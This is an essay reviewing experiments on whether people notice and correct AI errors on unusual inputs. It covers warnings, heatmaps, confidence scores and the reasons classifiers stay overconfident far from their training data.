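*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) tested 175 adults on two kinds of picture question. Participants had to tell apart two similar animals, such as a leopard and a jaguar, or say which of two photographs showed more people. The recommendations came from real image models. Each participant answered 32 questions in eight sets of four, with two right and two wrong recommendations in each set.

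The researchers chose the questions by hand so that one of the two wrong recommendations in each set was "abnormal". In the crowd task, this meant that one or both photographs were visibly dark, blurred or marred by glitches. In the animal task, it meant that the model gave both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities, even though the photograph could look fine. Participants could learn this only from a short video about the prediction, and some had no access to the videos.

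The table gives the share of recommendations that people rejected when they saw one.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice, normal | Wrong advice, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 9.3% | 15.4% | 28.4% |
| Crowds | 9.6% | 30.3% | 40.6% |

People rejected wrong advice more often when something about it was abnormal, by 13 percentage points for animals and 10 for crowds. Even so, they followed 72% of the abnormal recommendations about animals and 59% of those about crowds. On the questions where the advice was wrong, people were right 58% of the time for animals and 71% for crowds without the advice, but only about 22% and 35% of the time with it.

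The crowd result is the better evidence that visible oddness matters, since everyone could see the poor photographs. The animal result is harder to explain, because many participants rejected a recommendation without seeing the probabilities that made it abnormal. Something else must have contributed. Photographs that a model classifies with low confidence may often look odd to people too. Or the right answer may have been easier to see in those photographs, so that people rejected the recommendation more often without noticing anything abnormal about it.

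Neither result shows that people were better at telling right advice from wrong on abnormal items, because the advice in the experiment was right only on normal ones. Someone who distrusted the model whenever a photograph was blurred, regardless of whether its advice was right, would have produced the same figures.

People rejected far more wrong advice about crowds than about animals, whether or not the advice was abnormal. Suresh and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how hard the tasks were. Without advice, people were right 72% of the time on crowds but only 59% on animals, so their own answers were a better alternative to the advice on crowds. The difficulty of the animal task also makes the low rejection rates there seem more reasonable. Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, but the models had been right on 72% to 93% of earlier test questions, depending on the set. A person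 who is right 59% of the time, and who knew only those figures, would be sensible to follow an ordinary-looking recommendation. The case for doing so is much weaker when the model rates two animals as about equally likely, and the person might as well rely on their own judgment.

### Seeing how the model works

All four studies tested some version of the idea that showing people a model's reasoning can help them spot its errors on unusual inputs, and none found that it reliably helped. The reasoning might show, for instance, that each bathroom adds $350,000, which is enough to explain why the model's price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is so high.

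In the flat experiments, some participants saw the formula with its numbers and others saw only the price. Those who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat and made larger errors on the two-bathroom flat. Both results appeared again in the second experiment. The two-bathroom result is less secure, because the researchers had planned to compare how far people moved from the model's price, and the formula made no significant difference to that measure there. They found the larger errors in an analysis they added afterwards.

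Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who have a formula to study may pay less attention to the flat and so miss its strange layout. Those who couldn't see the formula also had an accidental advantage. Before seeing the model's price, everyone had to guess it, and those without the formula guessed too low on the odd flats. They may then have kept their own estimates near that low figure, an example of anchoring. The researchers infer that these people wrongly assumed the model would allow for the layout, but the low guesses are their only evidence because they didn't ask people what they assumed. In ordinary use, that assumption could be harmful, because someone who believes the model has already allowed for the layout has no reason to correct its price.

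In the third experiment the disadvantage disappeared. Participants priced all twelve flats before they heard anything about a model. They then saw each flat again with their first estimate and the model's price, and could revise their estimate. On both odd flats, people who saw the formula now moved about as far from the model's price as people who didn't. Pricing the flats first may have made people look at them properly and notice the extra bathrooms before the formula could distract them. Alternatively, seeing their first estimate on the screen may have pulled their final answer towards it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it also differed in other ways. For example, participants practised on three flats instead of ten and no longer had to guess the model's price. A fourth experiment, in which some people saw a warning about the layout, tested more directly whether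 the formula distracts people.

In the third experiment, the model was also described to one group as a human expert. This made no significant difference to how much weight people gave its estimates, so their tendency to stay close to the advice on these flats doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants experiment with the model. In the tasks about defendants, they could move a slider to make the defendant older or younger and see whether the prediction changed. This didn't improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, though in principle it could help people discover that a model handles young people badly. In the pretrial task, the group that had the tool throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often. People who had used the slider were more likely to say that age had influenced their own predictions, so it drew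 their attention to the feature that defined the shift. But they seem to have treated age as a fact about the defendant rather than a reason to doubt the model. Many of them still found the AI's help more useful than people without the tool did.

The four videos in *Misplaced Trust* had a similar effect. They described how the model was built, what data it had learned from, how accurate it was on similar questions and what it had predicted for the current one. In the crowd task, people who had to watch all four followed the advice 8 percentage points more often than people who saw only the recommendation. In the animal task, the increase was 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. The videos did not raise accuracy on questions where the advice was wrong, and people did not follow a model more closely when the video reported a higher accuracy.

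One of these videos was in effect an early test of showing people that a model is unsure. For the abnormal animal questions, it displayed the two very low, nearly equal probabilities. Suresh and colleagues found that, across all participants, people who watched it did not reject the recommendation more often, though one would expect them to. They followed abnormal recommendations slightly more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

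The video's effect varied somewhat with participants' scores on a test of mathematics, logic and machine learning, which everyone took before the main task. In the animal task, participants who did well in mathematics and logic rejected more abnormal advice after watching the video, and those who did badly rejected less. The high scorers may have understood the numbers in the video, and the low scorers may have taken them as a sign of technical competence. This evidence is weak, because only one of the five groups showed a statistically significant difference, and it had 31 members. Some participants also chose whether to watch, so those who did may have differed from the rest to begin with. In the crowd task, the equivalent video showed how many people the model had counted in each photograph, with no indication of uncertainty. The lowest-scoring group followed significantly more of the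 abnormal advice after watching it.

The strongest test, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, used medical professionals. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. An AI model gave its own ratings from the patient's chest X-ray.

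Some of the ratings came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, such as areas of low bone density for the model that reacted to age. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and discount the rating.

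The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, gives the results for both groups:

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, clinicians were 73% accurate on two cases. Advice from a biased model lowered their accuracy to about 62%, or 64% when it came with a heatmap that made the bias nearly obvious. Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, the ability to recognise that a patient does *not* have a condition, because clinicians accepted diagnoses that the model had wrongly added. The University of Michigan describes one case in which some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap marked areas outside the lungs.

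Patients aged 85 are often in hospital with breathing trouble, so this study is more about a visible group on which a model errs than about rare inputs. It matters here because the clinicians could see the patient's age and full case history and, unlike the crowdworkers who judged defendants, had professional training for the task. They couldn't tell from a single case that the model's error was linked to age. The heatmap hinted at the link, but only to someone who knew what a heatmap represents and suspected that a model might be using the wrong part of the picture. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so the heatmap probably failed at comprehension, in the terms of the previous section.

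### Crowdworkers, artificial shifts and hand-picked cases

People respond to unusual inputs only partly, and how much they respond varies with the task. They respond most when they can see what is wrong and also have a decent answer of their own, as with the blurred crowds. With the young defendants, it is doubtful that they responded to anything unusual at all. How far these results apply to real decisions depends on who took part and how the researchers chose the cases.

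Most of the participants were crowdworkers or other volunteers with no particular expertise, and they had no personal stake in the flats they priced or the defendants they judged. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone in an experiment the same amount however well they did. Suresh and colleagues didn't reward right answers because people might have looked up the photographs online. Under the previous section's rule about effort, a person with nothing at stake should accept almost any advice that saves them work. These experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily people follow an AI when mistakes have serious consequences. The clinicians' results suggest that expertise alone doesn't solve the problem, but they too were filling in an online survey, with no patient at risk, and they were younger than the average clinician.

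The shifts were also artificial. Liu and colleagues looked for the division of the data that would most reduce the model's accuracy. They also compared five random samples of test cases and kept the one with the largest drop in accuracy. This is a reasonable way to give people a fair chance to notice a difference, but it reveals little about how large the differences are in practice. Real populations also tend to overlap. A court that starts using a model from another city will see somewhat more young defendants, but also many defendants like those in the model's training data. The age limits also affected human accuracy, because people found young defendants harder to judge too. The study therefore couldn't show what happens when a shift lowers the AI's accuracy but not people's.

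Hand-picked cases create a different problem. The model overpriced both of the odd flats, and every abnormal picture question came with wrong advice, so a participant who rejected the AI at the first sign of anything strange would have looked like a perfect judge. In real use, the AI is right on some unusual cases and wrong on others. Even in Liu and colleagues' study, where the researchers made the shift as damaging as they could, the AI was still right on 55% to 77% of the unusual cases. Of the three studies, only this one can provide evidence on whether people can tell right advice from wrong on unusual inputs, but its inputs looked the least unusual.

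All three thousand participants in the first three flat experiments saw the same two odd flats. The results are therefore very strong evidence of how people respond to those two flats, but much weaker evidence of how they respond to odd flats in general, and weaker still for odd X-rays. Suresh and colleagues used eight abnormal questions. Liu and colleagues used 180 out-of-distribution cases for each task, so their findings are the least likely to depend on a few peculiar examples.

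The models were also simple. A linear formula produced the prices, and a similar kind of model produced the predictions about defendants. A current system would make fewer and different mistakes on most of these tasks. For example, it might well add little to the price of a one-bedroom flat for a third bathroom. People would then meet fewer obvious errors, and the remaining errors would probably be harder to see.

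Direct replications of the flat and defendant experiments are hard to find, apart from a second experiment by the flat researchers themselves. Two studies from 2026 address the same problem, though neither singled out unusual inputs. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, more than 420 people without special expertise answered questions with help from the language model GPT-5-mini. One form of help made them significantly more accurate when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. The experimenters concluded that future tools need to help people recognise when to override the AI.

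*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* adds a reason to be cautious about encouraging people to override the AI. When participants in that experiment did so, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to fix one.

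## Experiments in which a warning says the input is unusual

In the experiments described so far, people had to notice the odd layout or the blurred photograph themselves. A warning on the case removes that step. If people then correct the AI well, inattention was the main obstacle. If they still follow it, the obstacle comes later. They may not see how the oddity affects the advice, or they may have no better answer of their own. Few experiments have put such a warning on individual cases, and the strength of their evidence varies considerably.

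### Red text on the odd flats

For their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 800 new people from Mechanical Turk and paid each of them $1. Half saw the model's formula and half saw only its predicted prices. A random half of each group also saw a warning on the unusual flats, making four groups of about 200.

The warning was in red. One line called for attention and stated that the flat had "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms". Another asked people to consider the unusual configuration when making their predictions. Neither line mentioned the model or suggested that its price was too high, so participants had to work that out.

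Everyone practised on five flats and then priced five ordinary ones. After those came the invented flat from the earlier experiments, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and a stranger one with the same rooms squeezed into 350 square feet. The two appeared in random order with an ordinary flat between them. For the smaller flat, the model's formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 350 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,140,000.

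The ordinary flat in the middle had one bedroom, one bathroom and 788 square feet. The formula valued it at $878,000, although it was more than twice the size.

To avoid anchoring, the researchers no longer asked people to guess the model's price before seeing it.

On both odd flats, people who saw the warning gave prices further below the model's than people who did not. The published test statistics imply a moderate shift of about a third of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the warning would have given the lower price about 60% of the time.

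Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who didn't. With the warning, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It disappeared for the larger flat. For the smaller flat, people who saw the formula still stayed closer to the model's price, but the difference was about half as large as without the warning, and the experiment was too small to show whether it was real. The evidence that a warning undoes the harm of showing the formula is good for the larger flat but weaker for the smaller one.

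A rough calculation from the same statistics suggests that the warning helped people who saw the formula more than people who saw just the price. On the larger flat, it lowered estimates by about half a standard deviation in the first group and about 0.15 in the second. On the smaller flat, the figures were about 0.45 and 0.26. This fits the researchers' explanation that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the flat itself. People with less to read may already have noticed the bathrooms, in which case the warning gave them little new information.

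Neither odd flat has a sale price, so nobody can tell how much the warning improved people's estimates or how many people overcorrected. The model overpriced both flats, so someone who took $200,000 off any price shown with red text, without considering the bathrooms, would have seemed to recognize the model's mistake. The ordinary flat shown between the two could have shown whether the warning also made people suspicious of the next price, but the planned tests covered only the odd flats.

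The red warning text appeared after ten flats without any, which was a strong hint that the researchers expected a reaction, and a participant who wanted to be helpful would give them one. The warning also appeared only twice, so participants had no time to grow tired of it. An estate agent who saw it several times a day might respond less.

### Adjusting every prediction by the same amount

The flat experiment measured only how far people's estimates moved from the model's prediction. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people's final estimates were from the best available prediction, so both overcorrecting and undercorrecting count as errors. Its *bias adjustment* framework treats a final estimate as the AI's prediction plus the person's adjustment.

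In a simple version, suppose a model overestimates by an amount b on a certain kind of case. A person who subtracts a from its prediction will miss the best estimate by

|a − b|,

so the ideal adjustment is a = b. Take a model that overprices ordinary flats by $50,000 and odd ones by $450,000. The ideal person takes $50,000 off the first kind and $450,000 off the second. Someone who has a general sense that the model runs high might take $250,000 off every flat. That person is $200,000 too low on ordinary flats and $200,000 too high on odd ones.

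DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call this *naive adjusting*. People should adjust more on outliers than on ordinary cases, but they make adjustments that are too similar. The adjustments can differ and still be too similar. If the right adjustments are $50,000 for an ordinary case and $450,000 for an outlier, a person who takes off $150,000 and $350,000 correctly adjusts more on the outlier but is still $100,000 out each time.

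If half the flats are odd, no single adjustment can bring the average miss below $200,000, which is half the difference between the two biases. If only one flat in ten is odd, a person who always subtracts $50,000 is exactly right on nine flats and $400,000 out on the tenth, so their average miss is $40,000. Someone judging by that average would see little reason to change, even though the method is far off on every odd flat.

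In an online experiment, some participants saw a mix of ordinary cases and outliers, while others saw only one kind. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that those who saw both deviated from the best prediction by 143% to 176% more than those who saw one kind, or about two and a half times as much. In the example, if people who saw only one kind of flat typically missed the ideal by $80,000, the naive adjuster's miss of $200,000 would be 150% larger.

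People who saw only outliers did much better than people who saw a mix of outliers and ordinary cases. Participants could therefore correct adequately for outliers, so a lack of usable alternatives can't explain the mixed group's poor results. People in that group either failed to tell the two kinds of case apart or failed to treat them differently enough.

To explain this behavior, Balakrishnan, one of the researchers, compares it in *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI* to taking advice from a trusted adviser. People tend to follow all of such an adviser's suggestions to the same high degree. That makes sense when the adviser's quality is steady, but not with a model that is excellent on familiar cases and poor on others.

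The second experiment tested a *warning*, which appeared when a case's feature values were outliers, and an *endorsement*, which appeared when they were not. Warnings reduced the average deviation from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%.

The table estimates how much of the problem this solves. It sets the deviation of people who face only one kind of case at 100, and applies the reductions from the second experiment to the starting point from the first. The figures are only a rough guide because the experiments were separate.

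| Cases and messages | Deviation from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| One kind of case | 100 |
| Mixture, no message | 243 to 276 |
| Mixture with endorsements | 175 to 199 |
| Mixture with warnings | 158 to 179 |
| Mixture with both | 124 to 141 |

People who received both messages would come fairly close to the accuracy of those who never had to distinguish the cases. If they received only warnings, a good part of the gap in accuracy would remain.

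Combining warnings with endorsements worked better than warnings alone, which is a little surprising. If every outlier carries a warning, a case without one must be ordinary, so an endorsement adds no information. Participants apparently didn't fully draw this conclusion, or didn't keep it in mind from case to case. This matters for design because most alert systems show nothing when all is well and leave people to infer that they can trust the advice.

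If its labels were always right, this experiment could not show one risk of endorsements. A detector that misses an outlier would attach a reassuring message to a case that needed a warning. In a system that only gives warnings, the person would see no message for that case and might keep some of their ordinary caution.

A third experiment dealt with cases whose features lie only slightly outside the range of the training data, which DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call "fringeliers". If the largest flat in the training data has 2,000 square feet, one with 2,050 is outside the range, but the model is unlikely to be badly wrong about it. A person who takes the warning literally could subtract far too much from the model's estimate. The researchers report that warnings and endorsements still helped when such cases were present. This makes the finding more useful in practice, since any real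 detector needs a cutoff and many cases will fall close to it.

Whether a warning appears at all depends on how the system defines an outlier. A check on each feature separately would pass the three-bathroom flat, because plenty of flats have one bedroom and plenty have three bathrooms. Only the combination is rare. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues cite work on *Mahalanobis distance*, a standard measure that takes account of how features go together. For two features it is the square root of

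D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which each feature differs from its average, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose that the correlation between bedrooms and bathrooms is 0.8. A flat with bedrooms one standard deviation *below* average and bathrooms 1.5 above has D² = 5.65/0.36, a distance of about 4. If bedrooms were one standard deviation *above* average instead, the distance would be about 1.5. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag the first flat and pass the second, although each feature taken alone is equally far from its average in both.

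### Doctors and alerts on chest X-rays

The people in these experiments were doing an unfamiliar task online. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) instead studied physicians, who could compare the AI's advice with their own professional knowledge. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, four radiologists and four other doctors looked at 26 chest X-rays, each with an AI's assessment of whether the patient had pneumonia, and talked aloud as they decided.

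The researchers tried alerts for four kinds of anomaly. One flagged an unusual input, an X-ray that looked like a child's, which can cause problems for a model trained on adults. Another flagged an explanation whose heatmap highlighted an area outside the lungs. The other two flagged very high and very low confidence. Each alert was a short phrase with a coloured box around the anomaly. The box was green for high confidence and red for the rest. On some X-rays, the doctors also saw a longer version of the alert. For child-like X-rays, it included two examples of typical training images.

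Four of the eight participants said the alert on child-like X-rays led them to disregard the AI. One explained that the image seemed to be outside what the model had learned. Another participant thought an AI that made excuses for itself was "more of a nuisance than anything". A third said the confidence figure was all they needed, and a fourth had to read the alert several times to understand it. None of the participants found the example training images useful for this task, though three thought such images might help with rarer diseases or with junior doctors.

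Relying on the model's confidence figure alone is risky because it tends to be too high on unusual inputs. A warning that the input is unusual could be useful because it doesn't depend on that figure.

Alerts on anomalous heatmaps produced a different reaction. One doctor said that the alert increased their confidence in the AI, because the system had at least detected that its heatmap was probably in the wrong place. This could be reasonable, since a system that reliably flags its own failures deserves more trust on the cases it doesn't flag, but it would be a mistake to trust the flagged answer more. Another doctor found the wording confusing because it could suggest that the AI had an exceptional insight into the case. Both doctors had noticed the alert, and their difficulty was with comprehension, in the sense used in the earlier section.

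Even without an alert, participants often dismissed the strange heatmaps. One saw the neck and head highlighted and immediately said it made no sense. The clinicians in the *JAMA* study did much worse with misleading heatmaps, but those heatmaps highlighted subtler areas, and nobody had asked the clinicians to think aloud.

All four non-radiologists wanted the alert on child-like X-rays, but only one of the four radiologists did. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so have more to gain from knowing when it is unreliable. That may explain their preference, but it doesn't show that the alert would improve their decisions. Doctors who rely on the AI because they read X-rays poorly are less able to read one themselves after rejecting its answer. The study didn't measure whether alerts made these doctors more accurate.

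Familiarity with AI may matter too. The three participants who knew most about it were the most positive about the input alert. A larger study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found a similar pattern with a different remedy. Withholding uncertain AI advice restored all 9 points of accuracy that clinicians with experience of such tools had lost, but only 3 of the 12 points that other clinicians had lost.

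A doctor who ignored the AI on every child-like X-ray would have rejected some correct answers. Radensky and colleagues wanted as many wrong answers as right ones on these images but had too few wrong ones, so they took an X-ray that the model had classified correctly with 73% confidence and presented it as a wrong answer with 60% confidence.

### Why confidence alerts made no difference to radiologists

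In a follow-up study, Radensky and colleagues measured accuracy, but only for the alerts about high and low confidence. Radiologists had liked these best, while the heatmaps and the alerts about unusual inputs seemed to need substantial redesign. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about alerts on unusual inputs, although it bears on whether experts respond to alerts of this general kind.

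Thirty-three radiologists judged two sets of nine X-rays, one with alerts and one without. For each image, they first rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that it showed signs suspicious for pneumonia. They then saw the AI's opinion and confidence, with a heatmap if the AI suspected pneumonia, and rated the image again. The researchers compared how much closer the radiologists moved to the right answer with and without an alert, separately for correct and incorrect advice at high and low confidence. None of the four comparisons showed a significant effect. The radiologists also did not significantly prefer the assistant with alerts.

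Radensky and colleagues offer three reasons:

- The flagged confidence levels were already extreme. The percentage was on the screen, and a radiologist who sees that an AI is barely above 50% hardly needs an alert to know it is unsure. An alert might add more if it marked a figure that looks ordinary but is unusual for that model, such as 78% from a system that rarely goes so high.
- The X-rays were probably too easy. To be sure of the right answers, the researchers kept only images on which five expert radiologists agreed. Participants were right before seeing the AI on an average of seven of the eight images with extreme confidence, which left little room for improvement.
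- The alerts were shorter than in the first study and may have been easier to overlook.

The small amount of data may be a more basic problem. The study had only eight X-rays for four kinds of advice, so each comparison was between one image with an alert and one without. The statistical test ignores anyone whose rating changed by the same amount on both images, and the published figures are so small that the test must have ignored at least 20 of the 33 radiologists in every comparison. Most of those radiologists probably didn't change their ratings at all. The study found no sign that the alerts helped, but it could easily have missed a useful effect on harder images.

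The setting also differed from a radiologist's normal work. Participants were told to assume a cough and fever but had no other patient history, and they could not consider diagnoses other than pneumonia. Patient history and other possible diagnoses often give a doctor grounds to overrule an AI.

### What the warning adds to what people already know

The results look less contradictory when we consider what each message added to the rest of the screen. The red text helped more when the screen also showed a distracting formula than when it showed only a price. The messages in *Warnings and Endorsements* distinguished between cases that people were treating too similarly. The confidence alerts repeated a percentage that the radiologists could already see.

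The messages also differed in how much they revealed about the error. A buyer who reads that a home has an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms can guess that the model's price is too high and why, because few people would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms. An alert that an X-ray is unlike the training data gives a doctor reason to doubt the model, but doesn't indicate whether any error is a false positive or a missed case of pneumonia, so the doctor must re-examine the image to decide.

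It is less clear how much it helps to tell people what to do. The red text asked people to consider the layout, and the experiment had no version without that request, so it can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the information. Radensky and colleagues' alerts described the anomaly and let the doctor decide how to respond, but they differed from the red text in too many other ways for a comparison to show much.

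Better evidence comes from a related problem, in which the person has information that the model lacks. In Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to blend its forecast with their own in fixed proportions, whether or not their extra information was valuable for that product, and this raised their errors by 20% to 61%. Telling them which features the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%. A further intervention encouraged people to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for information the algorithm lacked. Balakrishnan reports that this lowered errors to 21% below their level with the list of features alone.

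An instruction of this kind could also suit unusual inputs. A flat buyer would be told to start from the model's price and correct it for the extra bathrooms, but to trust the model as much as before on everything else. This is better than general scepticism when the model handles most features of a case well and only one badly. If the whole input is unlike the model's training data, as when the classifier of cats and dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane, the model's answer is not worth adjusting and the person should make the judgement from scratch.

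Listing the algorithm's features helped people in the forecasting task, even though showing the formula did harm in the flat experiments. A list of features is much shorter than a formula with coefficients, and in the forecasting task it identified exactly what people needed to add.

### Greater distance and better judgment

The fourth flat experiment shows that a warning moved people away from the model's price, but not that it helped them tell good prices from bad. Suppose people take $200,000 off the model's price whenever they see a warning. If the model overprices all of those flats by $400,000, the average error falls by $200,000. But if a real detector flags 20 flats, and the model overprices 12 of them by $400,000 and is right about the other eight, the same discount reduces the error by $200,000 on 12 flats and adds $200,000 on eight, so the average error falls by only $40,000. An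 experiment that used only overpriced flats would therefore exaggerate the benefit fivefold, and there would be no benefit at all if the detector flagged equal numbers of overpriced and correctly priced flats.

*Warnings and Endorsements* provides stronger evidence because it included ordinary cases and measured how far people's predictions were from the best one. If warnings had merely made people adjust every prediction more, they would have done worse on ordinary cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that people's adjustments differed more between ordinary and unusual cases, as good judgment requires here.

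That is still not quite the same as telling right advice from wrong. Participants who saw only outliers could find a reasonable correction, so the model's errors on outliers must have been fairly regular. A person who learned one adjustment for flagged cases and another for the rest would have done well. In practice, an AI's estimate may be too high for one outlier, too low for the next and right for a third, and the label "outlier" doesn't distinguish them. The person would have to examine each case, and *Warnings and Endorsements* was not designed to test whether a warning makes people do so.

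Radensky and colleagues' follow-up had the most suitable structure, because it included correct and incorrect advice with and without alerts. But it had few images, most of them easy, and no alerts on unusual inputs. An experiment that combined the strengths of these designs would need to include many unusual cases, some of which the AI gets right, and show the warning to a random half of participants. It would also need a group working without the AI, and some false alarms, since a real detector would produce them.

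## Experiments that show the system's uncertainty or withhold its advice

Warning people about outliers requires building a detector, but most classifiers already calculate a confidence score for every answer. Designers therefore often show people that score or use it to decide when the system should give no advice. Both uses require the score to fall when the system is likely to be wrong, but on unusual inputs it often stays high because of the way classifiers calculate it.

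### Why confidence can stay high on a strange input

To classify an image x, a neural network first gives each category k a raw score f_k(x), which can be any number. A formula called *softmax* then converts the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100%:

confidence in k = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x)).

The system's confidence depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. If the categories are cats and dogs, scores of 3 and 1 give 88% confidence in "cat". Scores of −5 and −7 also give 88%, even if both are low because the picture looks like neither animal.

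Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in a common type of network, confidence can approach certainty as an input moves away from the training data. These networks divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. If the features of almost any input are multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each raw score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing.

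Suppose the raw scores for "cat" and "dog" differ by 1, which gives 73% confidence in "cat". If this gap grows in proportion to distance, confidence is 99.3% five times as far out and 99.995% ten times as far out, although the input is no more like a cat. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a standard remedy for overconfidence, only moves the problem farther out. Dividing by two would still leave 99.3% confidence ten times as far out. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence.

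The proof requires features that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs. It also concerns inputs far stranger than a flat with too many bathrooms. The evidence for milder cases comes from tests, such as the one in which most out-of-distribution images passed the confidence thresholds of 14 image models. The problem isn't inevitable. Hein and colleagues showed that another type of network gives all categories nearly equal probability when an input is far from its training data. They also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on images of random noise, which lowered the networks' confidence on unrelated photographs too.

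### Scoring atypicality separately

Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose that a model should report how atypical an input is alongside its confidence. The two scores can combine in four ways, which they illustrate with pictures of animals:

| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Usually reliable, as with an ordinary golden retriever | Possibly overconfident, as with a toy hog unlike anything in the training data |
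| Low confidence | Ambiguous, as with a picture that could count as a hog or a comic book | Untrustworthy, as with an origami hog |

A person who sees only the confidence score can't distinguish the golden retriever from the toy hog. With both scores, they would know to discount the high confidence on the toy.

The atypicality score requires little computation. The researchers take the network's internal description of each training image, fit a bell-shaped distribution to each category, and measure how improbable a new image is under the category that suits it best. The score accounts for how features vary together, much like the Mahalanobis distance in the previous section. For a language model, they measure how improbable the prompt's text is.

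A designer could also use atypicality to correct the confidence score, so that people see a single number. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that more atypical inputs needed larger corrections, and they built a method that adjusts the correction for atypicality. They tested it on a classifier of skin conditions without giving it skin-tone data. Accuracy was at least 69% for every skin-tone group, compared with at most 63% for any group under two standard methods, one of which used skin-tone data.

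An atypicality score can also fail, like the detector described earlier that could barely pick out pictures of dogs. Hein and colleagues cite reports that models that estimate how probable an input is can give high probabilities to inputs quite unlike their training data. The tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues also involved only models, so they don't show whether people would use a second number well.

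### Showing people a confidence score

An early experiment tested confidence scores under nearly ideal conditions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people from Mechanical Turk to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, gave their own answer, and then chose between it and the model's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. These figures were accurate because the model was well calibrated and the test cases came from the same data as its training cases.

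When people weren't shown the model's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the confidence figure made them switch more often when it was above 80%. It made little difference between 50% and 80%, although people seemed slightly less willing to switch when it was below 60%. The figure therefore encouraged people to accept confident answers more than it discouraged them from accepting doubtful ones.

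Showing people the model's confidence didn't make their final answers significantly more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own, while the model was right 75% of the time and was more accurate than people at every confidence level. Low confidence was a reason to trust the model less, but its answer was still more likely to be right than the person's own. When confidence was high, people mostly agreed with the model already, so they had few answers to switch.

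Some participants learned that the model didn't know whether the person was married, which they could see themselves. They didn't override the model more often. This was reasonable, because the model was almost as accurate without that fact (83% compared with 84%). The experiment could also have missed modest effects, because each of its eight versions had only nine people.

If people respond to a well-calibrated score mainly by following confident answers, an overconfident score on unusual inputs will probably lead them to follow wrong answers. The census experiment couldn't test this because it had no shifted cases. Showing low confidence may not keep people from following wrong answers. The nearly equal probabilities in Suresh and colleagues' videos didn't make people reject more advice, and low-confidence alerts had no measurable effect on radiologists.

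### Confident mistakes and later trust

People who discover that a confident answer was wrong may stop believing the AI's confidence scores altogether. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions were about invented facts, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up.

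In normal operation, the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly. One group saw only normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal ones.

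The group that saw the five confident mistakes bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the other group, and judged 78% of answers correctly instead of 89%. After the mistakes, they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Right answers given with very low confidence also reduced earnings, to 4.2 cents, but affected bets less.

After seeing the system make confident mistakes, people regained their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sooner than their willingness to act on that judgment. In an experiment that varied the number of these mistakes, people who had seen five judged 90% of the last 20 answers correctly, compared with 92% among people who had seen none. But they still bet only 5.3 cents on average, while people who had seen none bet 6.8 cents.

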